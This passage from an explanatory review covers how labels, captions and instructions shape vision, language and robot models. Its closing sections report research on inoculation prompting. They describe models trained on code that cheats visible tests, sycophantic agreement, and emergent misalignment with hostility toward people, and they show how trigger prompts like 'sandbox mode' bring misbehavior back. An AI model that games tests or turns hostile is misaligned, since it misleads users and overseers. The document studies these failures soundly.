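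Networks trained with spoken names had two advantages over those trained with one-hot codes. They were harder to fool with small, deliberately misleading changes to the pictures, and two of the three network designs learned more from 1% to 20% of the training data. But networks trained with the reordered recordings or the blobs had the same advantages. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the advantages to the size of the labels and the variety of numbers in them, since a richer target may give a stronger error signal. The comparison with one-hot codes is less reliable than the comparison among the large labels, because the networks with large labels trained for 600 rounds instead of 200 and used a different error function.

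Random strings worked as well as real web addresses in training language models, which is another case where grouping was enough.

The contents of the groups matter far more than their names. Mehta and Bonner (2026, *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*) sorted the million or so ImageNet pictures into a few very broad groups. They fed the pictures to an existing network, found the direction in which its hidden representations varied most, and split the pictures into two groups at the median. Splitting along a second direction gave four groups, and a third gave eight. They then trained new networks from scratch to predict each picture's group. With eight groups, a label carries at most three bits of information, compared with about ten for ImageNet's usual thousand categories.

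Researchers compared these networks with people using representational similarity analysis. In this method, they list the distance between the network's representations of each pair of pictures, make the same list from people's judgements or brain activity, and calculate the rank correlation between the two lists. If dog and cat are the closest pair in both lists, and dog and car the most distant, the correlation for those three pictures is 1. The method doesn't require matching individual units in the network to brain cells.

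Networks trained on as few as eight groups resembled the higher visual areas of humans and macaques at least as closely as a network trained on the thousand categories did. They also agreed better with human judgements of similarity than any other network in the comparison, including CLIP. The judgements came from 4.7 million trials in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out.

When Mehta and Bonner formed the groups from raw pixels, the groups reflected brightness and contrast, and the networks trained on them were less similar to the brain than an untrained network. A good grouping therefore needs a source other than raw pixels. Some of the groups came from CLIP, which had learned from captions, so language may have influenced them indirectly. But the results were similar with groups from DINOv3, a network trained only on images.

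Networks can also find groups that nobody has labelled. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) followed GPT-2, a small language model, as it learned verbs such as "give" and "sell", which take a recipient after "to", and verbs such as "go" and "walk", which take a destination. They compared the model's predictions for the word after "to the". The predictions for the two classes diverged about 50 training steps before the predictions for verbs within the same class did. A simple model that only counted which words occurred together showed the opposite order. GPT-2 formed these classes without category labels, but it learned from text, so the result doesn't show abstraction without language.

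### Descriptions and random words

CLIP makes it possible to test knowledge from text separately, because the experimenter can keep the category's name and change only what follows it. Earlier researchers had asked the language model GPT-3 to describe each category and added the descriptions to CLIP's prompts, as in "waffle, which has a round shape". If D_w is the set of such texts for the word w, the score is their average match with the picture x:

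score(x, w) = (1/|D_w|) · Σ_{d in D_w} s(x, d)

This raised accuracy, apparently because CLIP could now match pictures to the features described. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m". The table shows the average accuracy on eight collections of pictures.

| Text in the prompt | Accuracy |
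|---|---|
| Name alone | 57.3% |
| Name and GPT-3's descriptions | 58.6% |
| Name and random words and characters | 58.6% |
| Name and a random set of descriptions, the same for every category | 58.2% |
| Name and the descriptions of another category | 55.0% |
| Name and the general kind of thing, such as "food" | 59.0% |

Random text did as well as the descriptions. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from averaging over many prompts, which makes the vector for each name depend less on the wording of any one prompt. When they used only the best-matching description instead of the average, accuracy fell below that of the name alone, although the benefit of a useful description should have been clear in that test.

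The content of the descriptions does affect CLIP's accuracy, though. Giving each category another category's descriptions lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and by nearly 10 points on satellite pictures. On 200 species of birds, however, swapping them made no difference (52.5% either way). Bird species differ in small details of plumage, so written knowledge ought to help most here. Either GPT-3's descriptions missed those details or CLIP couldn't use them.

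Naming the general kind of thing helped because some category names are ambiguous. "Boxer" can be a dog or an athlete, and "a photo of a breed: a boxer" makes clear that it's the dog. On the satellite pictures, whose categories have vague names such as "industrial", adding "land use" raised accuracy from 40.8% to 48.9%. The meaning of the added text doesn't fully explain the benefit, since "land use" also worked slightly better than "bird" on the bird pictures. Combining random text, descriptions and general kinds gave the best average, 60.2%.

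*Waffling around for Performance* used the descriptions as GPT-3 wrote them, including details like "a sour and spicy smell". A reply, *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024), chose descriptions for each category by checking which ones distinguished it in CLIP's vectors. These descriptions improved accuracy, both with and without averaging over category names. The two results are compatible, because a good description can help CLIP even though most of the early gains came from something else.

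Any description is also limited in what it can supply. Xie and Alanwar (2026) argue in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that text contains the relations between words but not the perceptual content the words stand for. They point to people born blind, who learn from language what animals look like. This knowledge agrees with sighted people's in most respects, but agrees least on color.

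### Captions compared with pictures alone

The most direct way to test what language contributes is to train without it. In self-supervised training, a network is given two altered copies of a picture, for example cropped and recolored, and learns to produce similar vectors for them. One such method, SimCLR, closely resembles CLIP's training, but uses a second copy of the picture in place of the caption. People still influence the result, because whoever chooses the alterations decides which differences the network should ignore.

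Radford and colleagues had reported that CLIP was much more robust than ordinary classifiers of equal accuracy. Ordinary networks lose about 12 percentage points when they move from ImageNet's own test to newly collected pictures of the same categories, and CLIP loses about 6. Many people credited the captions. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, measured what they call effective robustness:

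ρ = accuracy on the new pictures − accuracy that ordinary networks with the same ImageNet score achieve on them

If ordinary networks that score 75% on ImageNet score 63% on the new pictures, a network that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the new pictures has an effective robustness of 6 points.

To compare labels with captions fairly, the researchers needed pictures that had both. Many ImageNet pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that people had posted with 463,622 of them. Training with this text gave no more effective robustness than training with the category labels, and it gave lower accuracy on ImageNet (31.5% compared with 48.7%), although 94% of the texts contained the category name. Accuracy rose to 50.5% when the researchers replaced each text with a short one such as "a photo of a payphone", so the words beyond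 the category name had lowered accuracy on this test.

In a second experiment, they trained a network with SimCLR on 15 million varied Flickr pictures without the captions. They then searched the captions for ImageNet category names and trained an ordinary classifier on the matching pictures, about 11% of the total. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on collections of unusual pictures. CLIP, trained on the same 15 million pictures with all their captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The classifier's effective robustness was close to CLIP's.

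Fang and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the variety of the pictures. Captions help indirectly, since they let researchers collect varied pictures without paying anyone to label them. Even the second experiment used captions to find its labels, so the grouping of the pictures still depended on words.

Captions do help with abilities other than robustness. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, a self-supervised method, with the same network design on the same 10 million pictures, and tested both with linear probes.

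| Pictures to classify | CLIP, with captions | DINO, pictures alone |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| New pictures of ImageNet categories | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| Flowers | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |

The two networks were about equal on general categories, but CLIP was 21 points better on car models. People who post a picture of a car often name the model, so CLIP probably learned from the captions to separate models that may differ only in a grille or a headlight, details a network could otherwise treat as unimportant. When the researchers connected each network to a language model and asked about writing in pictures, CLIP also did better, with 47.5% of answers right compared with 40.0%.

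In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of comparison with 2 billion pictures and networks of up to 7 billion parameters. They too attached each image network to a language model and scored the answers on 16 sets of questions about pictures. CLIP stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters, while the networks trained on pictures alone kept improving and had a higher average score than CLIP from 5 billion parameters onward.

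At 2 billion parameters, CLIP still led the image-only network by 53.0 to 50.8 because it was better at reading text and charts. The researchers then trained the image-only network on only the 1.3% of the pictures that showed charts, tables or documents, repeating them to keep the amount of training the same. Its score for text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4, above CLIP's 36.1, and its overall average rose to 53.7. So a different choice of pictures could make up for the missing captions.

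The network still depended partly on people's words. Another model that had learned from pictures and text selected the charts and documents, which are full of printed words, and the language model that answers the questions also learned from pictures and text. The best caption-trained networks also stayed ahead at high resolution, averaging 62.0 compared with 59.9. A network trained on pictures alone can't do zero-shot classification, because nothing in its training connects its vectors to words.

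Self-supervised and caption-trained networks still seem to perform about equally well on simple categories. In *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026), a self-supervised network assigned 96.3% of pictures to the right one of ten categories by finding the nearest category average. Two caption-trained networks scored 95.8% and 97.0%.

### Human judgements and the brain

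A network can be accurate without organising the world as people do, so several groups have asked whether language makes its hidden representations more human-like. *Language modulates vision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three image networks of the same basic design: MoCo, trained on pictures alone; ResNet-50, trained with category labels; and CLIP, trained with captions. Their agreement with human similarity judgements rose in that order.

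They then compared the networks with brain scans from four datasets of people looking at objects, focusing on the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects. CLIP explained some activity there that neither of the other networks could, mostly on the left side, which is the dominant side for language in most people. The result was the same in deaf people who use sign language.

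CLIP had also learned from far more pictures, which could account for much of its advantage. Chen, Liu and colleagues mention an earlier comparison on matched pictures in which that advantage shrank. To avoid this problem, they compared brains instead of networks, studying 33 people whose strokes had damaged connections but spared the visual region. If CLIP resembles the visual cortex because language influences what people see, the resemblance should be weaker in people whose visual region has lost its connections to language areas.

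The more intact a patient's connection to the left angular gyrus, an area that responds to language, the better CLIP matched the patient's visual activity (a correlation of 0.41) and the worse MoCo did (−0.50). The corresponding connection on the right side of the brain showed no such pattern. The finding suggests that language affects vision in adults while they look at things, or at least that the visual cortex changes after losing its connection to language areas.

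Parts of the evidence are weak. The patients saw only 14 fruits and vegetables, in gray, and judged whether each was typically red, a task that may itself use verbal knowledge. The researchers examined connections to six language areas and report the effect for one. They also say that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for the activity of this region, since monkeys and networks trained on pictures alone share much of its organisation.

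Text can predict visual brain activity even when the model processing it receives no pictures. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, used other models to caption 906 photographs, then turned the captions into vectors with language models trained only on text. The vectors predicted activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places almost as well as image networks did. They matched people's similarity judgements better than the features of networks trained only on pictures did. Longer captions with more visual detail generally worked best.

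A good caption lists what is in the scene, and these brain areas respond to what is in the scene. That is a simpler explanation than the idea that the people in the scanner, who had seen no captions, were putting the pictures into words. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) supports the simpler explanation. Image networks trained to produce caption vectors fit people's judgements better than networks trained on category labels. When people had judged pictures, the caption-trained networks also fit better than the caption vectors alone, which suggests that people use visual detail that captions leave out.

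The type of model that fits best also depends on the part of the brain. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared 37 models and found that image models better matched early visual areas and the underside of the brain, while language models better matched an area on the side of the brain.

Models trained without text can also become similar to the brain. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) trained versions of DINOv3 on pictures alone. The models were more similar to the brain when they were larger, trained for longer, and trained on the kind of pictures people take rather than satellite or microscope images. In *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), self-supervised video models had the highest overall similarity to the visual cortex. According to the same study, such scores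 are poor at telling models apart, so a small difference between models trained with and without text means little.

The networks trained on eight broad groups agreed with human judgements better than CLIP did. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea that captions make networks see as people do. People's judgements may depend largely on broad distinctions, such as living and man-made. Captions encourage a network to make these distinctions, which would explain CLIP's lead over MoCo, but training on a few groups without names can encourage them more directly.

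### Predicting language as an extra task

Language can also be an additional training target, alongside the main task. The network learns by minimising

L = L_task + λ · L_description

where L_description is the error in producing a description from the network's hidden representation, and λ sets how much that error counts. At test, the experimenter discards the part that writes descriptions. As with a category word used as a target, nothing is then missing from the input.

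Jesse Mu, Percy Liang and Noah Goodman tested how much the meaning of the words contributes in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification* (2020). In one task, a network saw four pictures that shared a concept, such as one colored shape to the left of another, and had to decide whether a new picture showed it too. In the other, it saw a few examples of unfamiliar bird species and had to name the species in a new picture. The network received descriptions only during training.

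They compared their method with an earlier one from *Learning with Latent Language* (2018), by Jacob Andreas, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine. That system first learns to judge whether a description fits a picture. Given examples of a new concept, it generates many descriptions, keeps the one that best fits the examples, and classifies new pictures by that description alone. Andreas and colleagues had found that it outperformed both a network without language and one trained to predict descriptions as an extra task.

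| Use of descriptions in training | Shapes | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 58.0% |
| As a bottleneck | 66.6% | 54.0% |
| As an extra target | 67.3% | 61.2% |

Mu and colleagues compared using descriptions as a bottleneck with using them as an extra training target. The two did about equally well on shapes, with a difference within the margin of error, but on birds the bottleneck did worse than using no language. A short sentence can fully describe an arrangement of shapes but not everything that distinguishes two similar birds, and a bottleneck loses whatever the sentence leaves out. When the descriptions are an extra target, the hidden representation can keep those details.

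The content of the descriptions mattered in this experiment, unlike in the one with spoken names. When Mu and colleagues attached descriptions to the wrong concepts, the benefit on birds disappeared and the results on shapes got worse. The likely reason is that the network already had the pictures grouped by concept. Four pictures that all contain a red square may be examples of "red", "square" or "red square", and the description specifies which.

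Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found a similar effect in *Tell Me Why!* (2022), with agents that learned by trial and error in a simulated world. An agent faced four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out, which might differ in color, shape or texture. This is difficult because an object is odd only in comparison with the others. Agents trained on rewards alone largely failed to learn the harder versions, but agents that also had to predict an explanation of why a choice was right or wrong learned them.

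In a further experiment, the odd object in training always differed in color, shape and texture at once, so the agents couldn't tell from the rewards which property mattered. Each agent received explanations that mentioned only one of these properties, and the property varied between agents. In the test, the researchers made one object odd in color, another in shape and a third in texture. The agents mostly chose the object that was odd in the property their explanations had mentioned, although they received no explanations during the test.

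Lampinen and colleagues also tried giving the agents the explanations as inputs instead of targets, but this did not help them. An agent has to work out from the objects themselves which one is odd and why in order to predict an explanation, but it can skip that step when it is given the explanation.

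## Models that take an instruction as input

An instruction names the task, while a category word names what is in the example. A given animal has only one right category word, but the same photograph can come with "What animal is this?", "What color is it?" or "Describe the background", and each requires a different output. A network can't get the answer by copying the instruction, and if it ignores the instruction, it will often do the wrong task.

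### When a network needs the instruction

Let l be the instruction, x the rest of the input and y the right output. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, give a limit on how much the instruction can add to what x already reveals:

I(l; y | x) = H(l | x) − H(l | x, y) ≤ H(l | x)

H(l | x) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which instruction was given when only x is known. H(l | x, y) is the uncertainty that remains when the output y is also known. Since H(l | x, y) can't be negative, the instruction can't add more than H(l | x) bits.

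Suppose a robot's camera shows a bowl, a drawer and a stove. If half of the training examples from this scene come with "put the bowl in the drawer" and half with "put the bowl on the stove", H(l | x) is 1 bit. If 99% come with the stove instruction, H(l | x) is 0.08 bits. If all of them do, it is zero, and the instruction adds no information to what the camera shows.

For a network trained on cross-entropy, I(l; y | x) is also the maximum amount by which using the instruction can reduce the average loss. Squared error behaves similarly. Suppose a movement toward the drawer is −1, a movement toward the stove is +1, and q is the share of examples with the stove instruction. A network that ignores the instruction does best by always predicting the average movement, which leaves an error of 4q(1 − q). This error is 1 when the two tasks are equally common. When q is 99%, it is only about 0.04,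 so training does very little to make the network use the instruction.

A network therefore needs the instruction only where the rest of the input doesn't determine the task, though it may use the instruction elsewhere too. If the scene and the instruction each determine the task, they are competing cues, and the data don't determine which one the network will rely on. Lian and colleagues argue that such data keep a model from learning to depend on the instruction. The limit doesn't show this, because it describes only the data, and a network could learn to rely on the instruction instead of the scene.

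### Instruction tuning

Language models first learn to continue text. In 2021 two groups showed that further training on many tasks, each described in words, made the models better at tasks they had not been trained on. This further training is called *instruction tuning*. Google trained FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters, on about 60 existing datasets, which the researchers rewrote as instructions and sorted into 12 groups by type of task. To test FLAN on one type, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they left that whole group out of training. FLAN beat GPT-3, a larger model without instruction tuning, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples. T0, from an international collaboration called BigScience, was trained and tested in a similar way. It matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets with a sixteenth as many parameters.

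These tests resemble zero-shot classification, except that the model faces a new task instead of a new category. It can attempt the task because the instruction is made up of familiar words.

The FLAN researchers also checked whether the instructions were responsible. They trained one version on the same inputs and outputs without instructions, and another with only the name of the task and dataset in front of each input. On new types of task, the average score was about 37 without instructions in training, 47 with names and 55 with full instructions. A name was enough to distinguish the training tasks, so the eight-point difference between names and full instructions probably came from the wording.

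Soon afterwards, Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick questioned how well models understood that wording. They gave models pairs of sentences and tried over 30 prompts for the task of judging whether the second sentence followed from the first. Some prompts were irrelevant, and others were misleading, such as one that asked about the sentiment of the text. Models trained on a few examples often learned just as fast with these prompts as with good ones. Instruction-tuned models, including T0, often did well with bad prompts even without examples.

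The limit predicts this for the models that were trained on examples. Every example belonged to the same task and came with the same prompt, so H(l | x) was zero and the models could do the task without using the prompt. In a follow-up study, people also ignored irrelevant instructions and did the intended task, but unlike the models, they followed misleading instructions.

In 2024 John Hewitt and colleagues trained language models on about a thousand good responses without showing them the requests. The trained models could still answer new requests. In direct comparisons, an automated judge preferred their answers to those of an instruction-tuned model about 43% of the time. Before this training, the models won less than 5% of the time.

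Here the instruction was missing during tuning and present at test, the reverse of the usual problem. This works because the original models' training text already contained many questions followed by answers. Tuning on responses needed only to make the models more likely to write an answer than, say, a list of further questions. This result isn't evidence that a network can learn to follow instructions without any in its training data.

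Newer models are much more sensitive to what a prompt means. An assistant that ignored its instructions would be of little use, because the same report may come with a request to summarise it, translate it or check its figures. Experiments on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025, also show this sensitivity directly. Prompts that looked alike but differed in meaning had very different effects on what the model learned (see inoculation prompting below). But a model that can follow instructions may stop doing so after further training on data in which it doesn't need them, as seems to have happened in robotics.

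### Robots that can guess their task

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of people operating a robot. Many tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with four parts of ten tasks each. In the Object part, each scene always has the same target, such as a can of soup. In the Goal part, the tasks share one arrangement of objects, so only the instruction identifies the task.

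In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, changing one condition at a time. Moving the camera lowered the success rate by an average of 62 percentage points, while rewording the instructions lowered it by 25. One of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well on the Object part with a blank instruction as with the right one. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the success rate dropped almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object.

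Fei and colleagues conclude that the models tend to ignore instructions completely, but their results don't support such a strong claim. OpenVLA, an older model, fell from 76.5% to 26.8% when the instructions were reworded, and rewording would not affect a model that ignored them.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movements. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. The scene for this task has a single target, so the instruction was never needed. A model could also put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on separately, but it failed when given one instruction to do both in that order.

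Lian and colleagues tested how much the instructions were needed by training a model without them. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained and tested with instructions. On the Object part of LIBERO, it scored 99.6%, compared with 98.8% with instructions. On the Goal part, it scored 9.8%, compared with 97.4% with instructions. The Goal part has ten tasks that start from the same scene, so guessing would score about 10%.

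That experiment shows that most of the tasks could be done without instructions, but it doesn't show what happens when a model always trained with instructions is then tested without them. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* by giving trained models an empty prompt.

| Model | Object, with instruction | Object, empty prompt | Goal, with instruction | Goal, empty prompt |
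|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

All four models inevitably did badly on the Goal part. The picture alone is enough for the Object part, as Lian and colleagues' model shows, but three of the four still lost between 23 and 59 points there. A fifth model, SmolVLA, fell from 89.2% to zero. These models evidently relied, to very different degrees, on an instruction they didn't need.

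Part of the loss may occur because the training data probably had no empty prompts. SmolVLA also failed all 12 trials with a single word as its prompt, but succeeded in 11 of 12 with the right instruction. Label dropout in training should prevent much of this loss on the Object part.

The results for OpenVLA-OFT differ somewhat. Fei and colleagues found that a blank instruction seriously hurt performance only on the part of LIBERO with long tasks, whereas Grant and colleagues found that performance also collapsed on the Goal part. The model has several versions, and the two groups may have tested different ones.

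A model that depends on having an instruction may still not act on its meaning. Grant and colleagues put "don't" in front of the instructions for π0.5, and it carried out the forbidden task in 29 of 30 trials. They also recorded the model's internal activity during one task and, when the robot faced a different scene, copied that activity into the part of the network that generates movements. In nearly every trial, the robot repeated the movements of the first task. When they did the same with a real robot arm after moving the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials. For each task, the network had apparently learned something closer to a path through space than to a concept such as "pick up the soup".

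### Why the studies disagree

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two robot models that also learn to predict future camera images. In simulated scenes with several objects within reach, the researchers changed the instruction to name a different object. The robot still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the model, and for the requested one in at most 13%. Results on real robots were similar.

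But the same models did worse when the researchers damaged the instruction. The table gives the range of success rates across the four models, always scored on the original task.

| Instruction at test | Object | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2–100.0% | 97.0–98.0% |
| Nouns replaced at random | 83.4–96.6% | 49.0–81.5% |
| Unrelated sentence | 49.2–87.0% | 4.0–12.0% |

On the Goal part, models given an unrelated sentence succeeded about as often as they would have by guessing, or less. When the nouns in the instruction were replaced, they often still did the right task. They had only ten instructions to tell apart, so the remaining words were probably enough to recognise many of them. A network can learn to treat each familiar instruction as little more than a one-hot code.

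Jiang and colleagues also trained linear probes on the hidden representations of the instruction's words, and the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly. This is not very surprising, because the object's name was one of those words. Their comparison of π0.5 before and after training on the robot data is more informative. Before that training, the representations in the middle layers were grouped by the object named in the instruction. Afterwards they were grouped mainly by scene, which the training data rewarded the model for recognising.

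Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, changed the instructions for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 in five ways. To measure how much the error in predicting recorded movements depended on the altered words, they replaced the activity in one layer with the activity produced by the original instruction and observed how the error changed. Empty instructions and reversed directions, such as "right" in place of "left", had a strong effect on both models. Synonyms and the names of objects that weren't in the scene had little effect.

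Wulff and Cangelosi ran most of these tests with a faster approximation of that procedure. Its results had a correlation of 0.95 with those of the exact version for GR00T N1.7, but only 0.09 for π0.5, so the detailed results for π0.5 are unreliable. They also compared every prediction with the original demonstration and never let the robot act. A larger error therefore shows that the words affected the predicted movement, but not that the robot would have followed the new instruction.

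The disagreements are therefore smaller than they look. A model trained on scenes with one target each doesn't need the instruction, and some models hardly use it, while SmolVLA depends on it entirely. When tasks share a scene, every model needs the instruction. The effect of changing an instruction also depends on the type of change. A synonym leaves the instruction recognisable, whereas a blank or an unrelated sentence is unlike anything in training and can disrupt the model without specifying a different task. Naming a different object is the best test of whether models follow instructions, and they do worst on it. Reversing a direction may have had a large effect because two plates can be in view at once, and only "left" or "right" identifies which one to use.

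Lian and colleagues tried to make a model rely more on its instructions by adding a reward to the training. If a is the action, Bayes' rule gives

log [π(a | x, l) / p(a | x)] = log p(l | a, x) − log p(l | x)

The left side compares the action's probability with and without the instruction, as classifier-free guidance does. The right side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction after seeing the action. Rewarding this quantity raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% on four simulated tasks, after training on recordings of real robots. But if a scene always comes with the same instruction, p(l | x) is already 1, and no action can make the instruction easier to guess. The method can make better use of varied data, but it still needs that data. A robot that has to fetch whichever object someone names should train on scenes in which people asked for different objects.

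### Asking for the unwanted behavior

In robotics, a model that does worse without its usual instruction has a defect, but *inoculation prompting* uses the same effect on purpose. It is used when the training examples for a language model teach something useful but also show a bad habit. Developers add an instruction to the examples that asks for the bad habit, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. If the method works, the model keeps the useful part and shows the habit much less.

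Two groups published the method in October 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it on four kinds of training data. In one, solutions to programming problems cheated by returning the exact value that a visible test expected. One of the instructions added during training asked for code that would pass the visible test but give wrong results for any other input. When tested without such an instruction, the model cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same examples without one. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also solved more problems than it had before training, although every training example was a cheat, presumably because the examples still taught it to write valid code.

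Another experiment used training data with a shortcut for rating the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In training, reviews that mentioned the ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and the others had 2 or lower. At test, the relationship was reversed. Adding "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" to the training prompts prevented much of the resulting drop in accuracy, and the best wording prevented most of it. Naming the wrong category, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse.

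The other two experiments used a small model that learned to agree with users about mathematics, and a model trained on persuasive but abusive replies from an internet forum. The method reduced both behaviours, but in the mathematics experiment its effect depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did. An instruction asking for praise made the model praise users less, but it still agreed with their mistakes.

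In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) separated two traits that always occurred together in the training data. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When they included "You always capitalize your responses", it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. In a repetition with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained with the Spanish instruction gave 75% of its answers in capitalized English when the test prompt included a request for short replies, but only 35% when it didn't.

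They then studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to express hostility toward people. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated the general misbehavior, though the model still wrote insecure code. The same sentence also worked with two other sets of examples, including one that showed only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

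### A simple model of the effect

Both groups give much the same explanation. Training changes a model to the extent that its outputs differ from the examples. If the instruction already makes the model produce the bad habit, its outputs differ little from the examples, so training puts little pressure on the model to make the habit more general. This is another case of competition between cues, in which the instruction predicts the habit before training starts.

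Wichers and colleagues put this into a formula. Let T be the strength of a habit, measured with or without the instruction, and let T* be its strength in the training examples. They assume that training brings the model to T* when the instruction is present, and that the change without the instruction is a fraction k of the change with it:

T(after, without) = T(before, without) + k · [T* − T(before, with)]

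Suppose the habit has a strength of 5 out of 100 before training and 90 in the examples, and k is 0.8. If the instruction alone raises the habit to 80, the trained model will show it at 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 13 when tested without the instruction. An irrelevant instruction that leaves the habit at 5 would give 5 + 0.8 × 85 = 73. An instruction that raises the habit to 95, above its level in the examples, would give 5 − 0.8 × 5 = 1, which is below the starting level.

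The formula also applies to useful traits in the examples. Suppose a useful trait starts at 10 and has a strength of 90 in the examples. If the instruction doesn't affect it, it ends up at 10 + 0.8 × 80 = 74. If the instruction also raises it to 60, it reaches only 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 34. The researchers observed this problem with GPT-4.1 mini when the examples were empathetic and playful. Asking for playfulness in training kept the model from learning empathy as well, probably because playful answers tend to be warm. When the examples were playful and brief, asking for brevity kept the model from becoming brief but left it nearly as playful as ordinary training would.

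In their measurements of eight traits, k was close to 1, and a little lower for large changes. The formula also suggests an easy way to choose an instruction: pick the one that brings out the habit most strongly before training. In four experiments, the correlation between this measure and the method's success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The measure was useless for a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, because none of the candidate instructions made it cheat. Some of them worked anyway, which the formula doesn't explain.

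### Why the meaning matters

An instruction that works this way has to evoke the habit from the start, so its meaning should matter. Tan and colleagues confirmed this on the insecure code. An instruction describing a model whose code "often has a subtle error of some sort" greatly reduced the general misbehavior. An almost identical instruction that mentioned only that users often ask for code had no such effect, and a meaningless marker didn't help either. Random strings had worked as well as real addresses as tags on web pages, but there the model had billions of tokens in which to learn what each string stood for.

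In another experiment, they first taught a model to answer in German when its prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". Then they trained it on more German answers, all with the prompt "You are Alice". The model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same training made the model answer in German as Bob too. "You are Alice" limited the effect of training only if the model already connected Alice with German. In a similar experiment that linked Alice to capital letters, the effect was weaker.

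An instruction's exact wording seems to matter as well as its meaning. Tan and colleagues trained a model on lists of numbers written by another model that had been told to love owls, and the share of answers naming the owl as a favorite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. Adding "You love owls" to the training prompts prevented this rise, and "You hate owls" worked equally well, but a prompt about loving birds in general didn't help. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude toward owls. Similarly, calling the assistant "malicious" worked much better than calling it "evil".

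### How the behavior comes back

Some evidence suggests that the model learns the habit and connects it to the instruction, rather than hardly learning it, as the explanation so far implies. Tan and colleagues tested their inoculated models with other prompts, and "You are evil" easily brought back the general misbehavior. "You write insecure code" also brought it back to some degree, as did "You write secure code", which is not a request for bad behavior.

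An earlier finding by other researchers fits this pattern. Training a model on insecure code didn't make it misbehave in general if the users in the training examples said they needed the code for teaching. Tan and colleagues tested such a model with the prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", and it misbehaved some of the time. The original model didn't misbehave with that prompt, so the training must have linked the prompt to misbehavior.

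O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to prevent such returns by using a new word that nobody would type by accident. A new word has no meaning yet, so they first taught it to a model with 120 billion parameters by training on 300 million tokens of invented documents. These described AI systems that behave badly in a "quarantine" mode, marked by the new word, and well otherwise. Next they trained the model to give dangerous advice about money, health and sport, always with a prompt that placed it in this mode. Finally, they tested it without the word.

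The model gave dangerous advice in 21% of its answers, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but without the documents. On tests of other kinds of misbehavior, the rates were 17% and 41%. The first model also kept harmless features of the training answers, such as replying in German.

The behavior still returned despite the new word when the researchers tested the model with prompts that put it in a similarly named mode without using the word itself.

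| Prompt at test | Dangerous advice | Other misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
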